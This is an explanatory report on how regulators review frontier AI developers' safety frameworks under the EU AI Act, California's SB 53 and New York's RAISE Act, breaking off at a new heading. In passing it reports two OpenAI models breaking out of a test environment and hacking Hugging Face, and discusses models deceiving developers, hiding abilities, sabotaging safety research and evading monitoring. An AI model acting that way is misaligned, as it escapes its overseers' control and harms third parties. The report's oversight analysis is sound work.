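# Supervisory review of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and the enforceability of binding orders

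## What a safety framework is and which laws require one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it looks for severe dangers in its models, what it does when it finds one, and when it holds a model back. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write these frameworks. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They began writing them voluntarily, and at first no AI law gave officials a say over what a framework contained or whether the company followed it.

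Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Officials must therefore decide how to respond to a framework that is vague or lenient, or that the company ignores, and whether an order to fix it would survive a court challenge. Their options depend on the framework's legal status, which differs between the EU, California and New York.

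### What a framework contains

California's statute, SB 53, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and lists ten topics that the developer must cover (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, archive copy). Most of these topics concern risk domains, capability thresholds, tests, safeguards, decision rules or internal responsibilities.

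A developer first chooses which risks its framework covers, since it tests only for dangers it has named. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well. A developer writing only for California could leave both out. Under SB 53's wording, it could probably also leave out a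 model that only advises a human hacker, because the cyberattack provision covers attacks without meaningful human oversight.

Within each domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds. The developer runs tests, called evaluations, to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and it must explain how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the protections. These protections are called safeguards, and they include filters that block dangerous requests and security around the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without its filters.

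Decision rules set out what the developer will do in response to test results. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, where a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers. The framework also assigns responsibility for running the tests and authority to stop a release. The remaining topics are the use of national and international standards, the response to serious incidents, the revision of the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's own monitoring.

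SB 53 sets no value under any of these headings, so the developer chooses its own thresholds and decides how good its safeguards have to be.

### From a test result to a release decision

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on those choices. Suppose that under a developer's framework, a model crosses the threshold for cyber offence if it takes over a simulated company network without human help in at least 20% of attempts. Above the threshold, the developer may release the model only if its filters block at least 95% of 400 test requests for help with attacks and its weights are stored in a more secure computing environment. The head of risk must sign the release.

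The test team runs 50 attempts and the model succeeds in 7, or 14%. At face value, the model is below the 20% threshold and the developer can release it. But with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26%, so the true rate could easily be above the threshold. The team also gave the model one hour per attempt and ordinary tools, and a determined attacker would give it more time and more tools.

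The framework, as it happens, calls for tests with the best tools the developer has. The team therefore repeats the exercise with better software and a longer time limit, and the model succeeds in 13 attempts out of 50, or 26%. It has crossed the threshold. (The interval now runs from about 16% to 40%, so a manager in a hurry could argue the statistics the other way. The rule needs to say whether the measured rate counts or one end of the interval.)

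The developer then tests its safeguards. The filters block 352 of the 400 requests (88%), but the rule requires 380, so the head of risk refuses to sign. Engineers retrain the filters and the score rises to 388, but they have seen the 400 requests by then, so the new score proves little. An outside tester writes 400 new requests, and the filters block 383. The security team moves the weights, the head of risk signs, and the developer releases the model with a model report, often called a system card, which records how it applied the framework to this model. In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played by the day of release.

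If the developer had set its threshold at 60% instead of 20%, both rounds of tests would have scored below it. The company could have released the model with the weak filters in the first week without breaking any promise in its framework. Some laws would let an official object to the 60% threshold itself, while others would let an official object only if the company broke a promise.

### The duty in the European Union

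Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), these duties include evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Article 55 does not prescribe a document called a framework.

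The document comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers that fall under Article 55, and its signatories commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework".

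By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller firms with no model near the frontier. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed.

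A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. That confirmation covers only the text of the Code, so a signatory's own framework can still fall short of what the Code calls for. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines followed a year later.

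### The duties in California and New York

SB 53 covers all frontier developers, but only large ones must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

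They must also review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The developer in the example could raise its threshold from 20% to 60%, explain why on its website, and from then on have to comply only with the weaker rule. Developers may also redact passages from the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

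Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite of it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The rewrite moved the act close to California's statute. Among other changes, legislators replaced a computing-power test in the definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

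California and New York now have the same ten topics, annual review and 30-day rule, but a difference in wording may matter. A Californian framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that named cyber offence as a risk and promised "appropriate testing" would be easier to challenge in New York.

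New York has also created an office to administer its law. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. The Act authorises DIGIT to write implementing rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but does not expressly empower it to order a company to change its framework. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

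### Three legal positions of one document

All safety frameworks were voluntary promises before 2025, and some still are. Neither California nor New York requires a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue to publish one. California's legislators passed SB 53 partly because they found that, although the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Breaking a voluntary promise can still have consequences under general law. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. The case is too new to show how effective general law will be at enforcing such promises.

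SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the framework in a second position, as a document the developer must publish and then follow. Both states' attorneys general can seek a civil penalty if a large developer publishes no compliant framework or fails to comply with its own. California's attorney general could act against the developer in the example for releasing the model after the first 50 attempts, because its framework called for better tools, but would have little basis for challenging a threshold of 60%, because neither statute sets a standard for how safe a threshold has to be. An attorney general could argue that a framework that skips one of the ten topics is not "compliant", and DIGIT's future rules could add grounds for challenging a framework in New York.

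Only the EU AI Act takes the third position, under which an authority may judge the framework inadequate. Article 55 obliges the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the framework is evidence of whether it has done so. The AI Office can conclude that it has not, even if the company fully followed its own rules. The Commission could therefore challenge the 60% threshold, but it would have to explain why 60% is too high, and the Act provides no figure to compare it with.

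Most of the large developers are in the second and third positions at once, which gives them opposing incentives. Under SB 53 the attorney general can enforce each precise promise, so a company's lawyers have a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely. But a vague framework is weak evidence before the EU's AI Office, which gives the company a reason to be specific. How strongly the second incentive offsets the first depends on whether the AI Office uses its power to judge frameworks.

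Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 for an approach close to the European one. They recommended that legislators start with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. They wrote that rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Their stated assumptions include that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better placed to assess a company's practices than to set detailed rules. Regulators can only make those assessments if they have capable staff, so Schuett and colleagues called for an urgent build-up of capacity. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance in July 2026.

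### Supervision, and why banks are the comparison

Supervision is continuing oversight of named companies by officials who can demand information and have discretion over what to do with it. Their daily work is judging whether a company's own risk management is good enough. In ordinary law enforcement, by contrast, a prosecutor or attorney general usually gets involved after a breach. Supervisors work with two main kinds of text, supervisory expectations and binding decisions. A supervisory expectation is a published statement of what supervisors consider good practice. It is not binding in itself, but a company that departs from it should be ready to explain why. The Code of Practice serves a similar purpose for AI, except that companies sign it. A binding decision formally obliges one named company to do something, usually by a set date, with a legal penalty if it does not.

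Bank supervision offers the closest finished example of the route from the first kind of text to the second. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published expectations on climate risk, examined the banks' own analyses of that risk, issued binding decisions to banks whose work fell short, and eventually imposed penalties. Its problem resembled the one AI supervisors face. Each bank wrote its own document about a danger with few past losses to learn from and no agreed way to measure it, and the supervisor had to explain why the document was not good enough. But the central bank could draw on decades of banking supervision, legal powers over capital and licences, and staff who already knew each bank from the inside. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and has no such history with the companies it oversees.

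## Reviewing the written framework

A supervisor's work on a safety framework starts with a desk review. Officials read the framework, and the model report for each model, before they go looking for evidence inside the company. They have four questions to answer:

1. Is every required element present?
2. Is each commitment specific enough that the company could break it?
3. Are the thresholds and safeguards adequate?
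4. Does the model report show that the company followed the framework?

A framework can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 60% threshold in the earlier example is precise, so officials could easily tell if a company broke its commitment, but the threshold may still be far too high.

European officials have little time to review a framework before the model is released. Under the Code of Practice, a company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the tightest case, that leaves the AI Office five business days to read it. The model report can arrive on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. Officials will therefore often compare the report with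 the framework after the public has started using the model.

### Is every required element present?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter consists of numbered commitments and measures, so officials can use it as a checklist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, Measure 1.1 requires a framework to set out when the company runs extra tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each risk tier (the Code's term for a capability threshold). The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions, who is responsible for what, and how it updates the framework.

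The Code also fixes a minimum list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. They looked for four similar domains and found all four only in Google DeepMind's framework. Cohere's framework expressly leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models replicating themselves, on the ground that research into their likelihood is still immature. A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must analyse such risks rather than leave them out, though it may conclude that they are low.

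The table lists the measures that matter most in a desk review, with wording or gaps that reviewers should ask about. The quoted phrases come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, mostly 2025 versions.

| Measure in the Code | What officials look for | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | All the contents described above | No estimate of when the next risk tier will arrive |
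| 2.1 | The four risks on the minimum list | Nothing on manipulation |
| 4.1 | Measurable tiers, reasons for them and a safety margin | "Severe" harm, with no test for severity |
| 4.2 | A rule that the company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | The company "may consider" a pause |
| 5.1 | Safeguards that hold up against determined attackers | A list of filters with no tier attached |
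| 6.1 and 6.2 | The kinds of thief that security must keep out, and how | "Appropriate information security standards" |
| 8.1 | Four responsibilities and who holds them | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Completeness is the easiest of the four tests to pass. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a sample framework into the public domain with headings that follow the Code, so a company can start from a document that already has every section. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford report, also found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies for most of the measures it covered. The report did not assess whether those passages would satisfy the law.

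A company that meets every commitment in a code of practice hasn't proved that it complies with the AI Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Act grants a formal presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards, which are technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. EU legislators have since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

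### Who is responsible for the risk

Measure 8.1 shows how much officials can learn from the document alone, because it concerns facts about the company's organisation that a framework can state. It requires the company to assign four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for managing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work. Assurance means advising the board, or another independent body, on whether the process is adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this kind of allocation among risk governance practices and cites the Code as an example.

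Companies may arrange these responsibilities to suit their structure, which makes it hard to say when a company has failed to meet them. On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report covers all of Commitment 8, including resources and risk culture, but concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. Its legal analysis uses the methods lawyers use to interpret a statute, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU principle that courts should read a provision so that it has practical effect. The report then draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist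 for Measure 8.1. Like a supervisory expectation, the checklist does not bind companies.

Measure 8.1 also sets conditions, and a company that meets all of them, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. This presumption gives no protection under the Act itself. The company must assign oversight to a specific board committee or a suitable independent body. OpenAI's framework meets this condition because it names the board's Safety and Security Committee and lets the board reverse management's decisions. Google DeepMind's refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without identifying them. Ownership of a risk must lie with executives who run the activities that create it, such as research or product development. Microsoft's framework gives authority over risk to designated senior executives, so officials would only need to check who those executives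 are and what else they run.

The condition for support and monitoring is stricter, because at least one senior executive must be responsible for it without also running research or product development. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw its implementation but also approved training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to check them. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the Chief Scientist. If the Chief Scientist also runs research and nobody else monitors the risks, Cohere would fail this condition.

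Most companies' written frameworks fall short on assurance. The assurance condition calls for someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit function. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, contained nothing on internal audit of AI risk. OpenAI would therefore lose the presumption on assurance, though it would meet the oversight condition.

A company that loses the presumption can still meet the measure by showing that its own arrangement is suitable and that the responsibilities are clear. For example, Anthropic's board had no dedicated risk committee under the 2025 framework, but Anthropic could argue that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that received the company's safety reports, did the same job.

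### Could the company break its promise?

Reviewers can test a clause by writing down the fact that would prove a breach. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promises to evaluate its models every three months or when performance increases sixfold. If four months pass without an evaluation, it has broken the promise. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of its compliance, which officials could check by looking at the audit dates.

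Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, provides for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. These "may be updated if deemed necessary" based on monitoring after release. No one could prove a breach of that clause, because the company can always reply that it did not deem an update necessary.

A commitment can be hard to enforce if the framework doesn't specify what would satisfy it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a model rated "high" risk until it has put safeguards in place. But according to Stelling and colleagues, the framework describes the safeguards against misuse as "potential safeguards" and does not commit OpenAI to any of them. Releasing such a model with no safeguards would clearly be a breach, but officials would find a breach much harder to show if OpenAI chose weak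 ones.

Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to keep some discretion while the technical methods are still changing. They also note that independent audits can hold a company to account where its public promises are vague. Officials could reasonably accept a discretionary clause if the framework names the person who decides, sets a date for the decision and requires written reasons. A company that failed to meet any of these requirements would be in breach of the procedure, even if nobody could say in advance what the right decision was.

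### Are the thresholds and safeguards adequate?

Officials must assess the substance of a framework to judge whether it is adequate, and the Code gives them criteria but no numbers. Under Measure 4.1, risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also apply a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model, the model may improve after the assessment, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

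Most companies have not supplied that justification. Every company that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept) in terms that an outsider could verify. None showed that its safeguards were sufficient to meet its own thresholds. Thresholds can also be too high. Meta's process for adding new risks to its assessment starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a whole threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues warn that this process may miss harmful capabilities short of that.

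OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example of a safety margin. OpenAI rates a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures this directly, so the company uses three substitutes and sets a "canary threshold" on each: professional hacking challenges, real vulnerabilities in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. A model that passes all three might still fall short of the High definition, but OpenAI treats it as High because it can't rule out that the model meets it.

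Officials should also ask where OpenAI set the canary thresholds and why. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, though the other tests may have mattered more in the decision.

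Officials can also compare companies' frameworks. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and its glossary sets that standard above best practice, which it defines by what companies in the field accept as working best. If a competitor has already adopted a stronger clause, a company will struggle to argue that such a clause is impractical. For example, Amazon's framework lists the encryption standards that protect its models, while xAI states in its own only that it has implemented appropriate standards. But every framework in the industry could be weak, and several companies measure their risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without officials noticing if they only compare frameworks with each other.

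### Does the model report match the framework?

For the last check, officials look in the model report for the result that matches each rule in the framework. The Code requires the report to explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. The report must include all relevant test results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can see what the model did. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators.

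OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex explains its cyber capability rating fairly well. A reader can follow the argument from the definition of High capability to the three tests, the limits of each test and the rating. By contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, according to Stelling and colleagues, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

In model reports, officials will also find decisions for which the framework has no rule. Martino Lena's opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives two examples from the system card of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. The company chose to risk overestimating the model's abilities, which is the safer error. It did the same in biology tests of GPT-5.3-Codex.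 OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Officials can't check that decision against the framework unless the framework limits how far monitoring may deteriorate.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points at which companies make such choices and require them to justify each one. Officials could then see which choices a company had made and whether its competitors had made the same ones. Lena deliberately doesn't define a good justification, so the proposal would make adequacy easier to discuss but wouldn't settle it.

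### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A High rating in cybersecurity brings several duties, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

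Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that the model's High cyber rating alone required misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but pointed out that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan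 Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

The two readings require different evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, an official has to show that OpenAI treated the model as High, which OpenAI itself had announced, and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, the official must also show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests, so in practice its own experts decide whether the duty applies.

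OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule out a High rating for cyber capability, but it treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as a reason not to apply them. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, particularly as an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. A framework should specify whether the company will apply safeguards when a test is inconclusive, and on OpenAI's account this one apparently left that open for autonomy.

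Publishing the clarification in a model report was also a problem. A model report is meant to show whether OpenAI followed its rules. If the company can also use the report to explain what a rule means, it can adjust the rule to fit the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, and that seems right whichever reading is correct.

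OpenAI's admission that the clause is ambiguous is enough for it to fail the test of specificity, so a desk reviewer would not have needed to decide who was right. An official who had tried to write down the facts that would prove a breach could have spotted the problem before the model existed. It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

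The clause came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its models' lack of autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

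The hack also raised doubts about the framework's highest rating, Critical. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. This strong promise depends on the definition of Critical, which refers to finding previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought a plain reading covered the hack, but he acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not meet that requirement. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

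### What published grades can tell a supervisor

Several organisations grade frameworks, and a busy supervisor might rely on their scores. The study by Stelling and colleagues examines the text of the frameworks in the most detail. They applied 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, in seven steps. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get by copying the best clause in the industry on every criterion, which is 54% across all four areas.

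| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The low totals partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they describe the result as aspirational. They also chose the weights themselves.

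The rankings depend heavily on the graders' judgement. Two researchers scored the frameworks, each covering different criteria, and two more reviewed the results. They had to decide, for instance, whether a company had "partially" addressed a topic (25%) or "moderately" addressed it (50%), and they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree. If all the criteria counted equally, a grader who gave 50% instead of 25% on a quarter of them would raise a company's total by about six points. That would be enough to lift Microsoft or Amazon, both on 18%, to the level of G42 in third place. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

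Stelling and colleagues score Meta narrowly above Google DeepMind, but other graders rank the two the other way round. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, also places Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the framework, where Meta makes more explicit commitments, while the other two graders also count things like safety research and model reports.

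Under the grading criteria, a company earns credit for having a process, whether or not the process is good. A developer with a 60% threshold could score well for having defined one. The grades therefore help in judging whether a framework is complete and specific, but they hardly help in judging whether it is adequate, and they can't show whether a company did what it promised.

A supervisor will get more use out of the 780 individual scores, since Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for each, with quotations, and suggested improvements. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest in governance, where officials can press hard because banks and airlines have long used risk committees and internal auditors and AI companies mostly haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best clauses in the industry add up to only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that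 some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. An official who demands a precise risk tolerance should expect the company to reply that nobody knows how to calculate one.

### When the company rewrites its framework

The whole desk review depends on a document that the company wrote and can change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. Version 2.2, from May 2025, presented the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its competitors did.

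If Anthropic had kept training a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, an official could have pointed to a broken promise under version 2.2, but the same conduct might not break any promise to pause under version 3.0. Anthropic could be as careful as before, but officials would have lost a rule they could check its conduct against.

Anthropic at least explained its changes at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 as evidence that a company can revise its framework openly. They contrast it with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, neither of which gave a clear justification. In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August, omitted both the thresholds and the commitment.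 Google DeepMind's version 2.0 listed what the company would monitor after release, including attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing, and version 3.0 replaced the list with a general reference to monitoring. Such changes may reflect lessons learned, or may affect only what the company publishes, but without stated reasons an outsider can't tell whether the company has improved or weakened its framework.

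A company that must publish its reasons can still weaken its framework, as long as it explains why. That is sufficient in California, where SB 53 requires only the new text and a justification. The Code of Practice gives officials more requirements to check. A signatory must record how and why it changed the framework, and must keep it at least state of the art. It must also assess whether the framework is adequate every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined it.

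Measure 4.2 also allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it remains committed to that rule even though it has removed the pause from its own policy. But Anthropic also writes the criteria for what is acceptable, which weakens the rule. Officials who keep the old criteria can at least compare them with the new ones and ask why a risk that was unacceptable last year is acceptable now.

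Officials also need to know which document they are reviewing. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose title suggests that the company wrote it with the new laws in mind. Stelling and colleagues graded the company's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one it regards as voluntary and give the authorities the thinner one. Officials should ask each company to state in writing which document it relies on to comply with each law, and which version was in force when it released each model.

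## Checking the framework against evidence from inside the company

A desk review can show that a framework is vague or that a model report ignores one of its rules, but it relies on documents the company wrote. In the earlier example, the model scored 14% in the first round of tests and 26% in the second, above the threshold of 20%. If the model report gave only the first score, officials would find nothing in either document to contradict it. They could discover the higher score only from the company's records, from someone who worked on the tests, or by testing the model themselves.

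Supervisors can get evidence from inside a company in ways that range from asking it a question to permanently assigning a team of officials to it. The European Commission has had the legal power to use several of these methods with model providers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office carries them out.

### Conversations and written requests

Since 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks and how they could improve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Engineers can speak more freely in such a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked. But if a company gives a vague answer, officials can do little except ask again or move to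 a formal request.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can formally request the documents that the Act already requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that ignores the request also risks a fine.

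How much officials learn depends on how they word the question. "Describe how you test for cyber capabilities" invites a polished essay. It would be better for officials to ask for a list of every cyber test the company ran on the model between two dates, with the tools, the time limit, the result and the names of the people who received it. If the developer in the example then left out the round that scored 26%, officials could prove its answer was incomplete as soon as they found the log.

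The Act also provides for a structured dialogue, which is more formal than the technical meetings. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office may open one under Article 92(7) before it requests access to a model, to learn about the company's internal testing, safeguards and risk mitigation. Officials can use it to find out which versions of the model exist and which tests are worth repeating, but the company also learns what they intend to look at. The dialogue is optional, so officials can skip it if they suspect that a company is hiding something.

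Mondaq's briefing describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as an application a company has built on its own model. It mentions no such powers for the models themselves. An official who wants to know why the head of risk signed a release may therefore have to ask in writing or rely on her agreeing to a meeting.

American investigators can question people directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also required Anthropic executives to testify. California's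 attorney general has served subpoenas on OpenAI. These are investigations into possible wrongdoing, whereas a supervisor can ask questions before anything has gone wrong.

### The first requests, in August 2026

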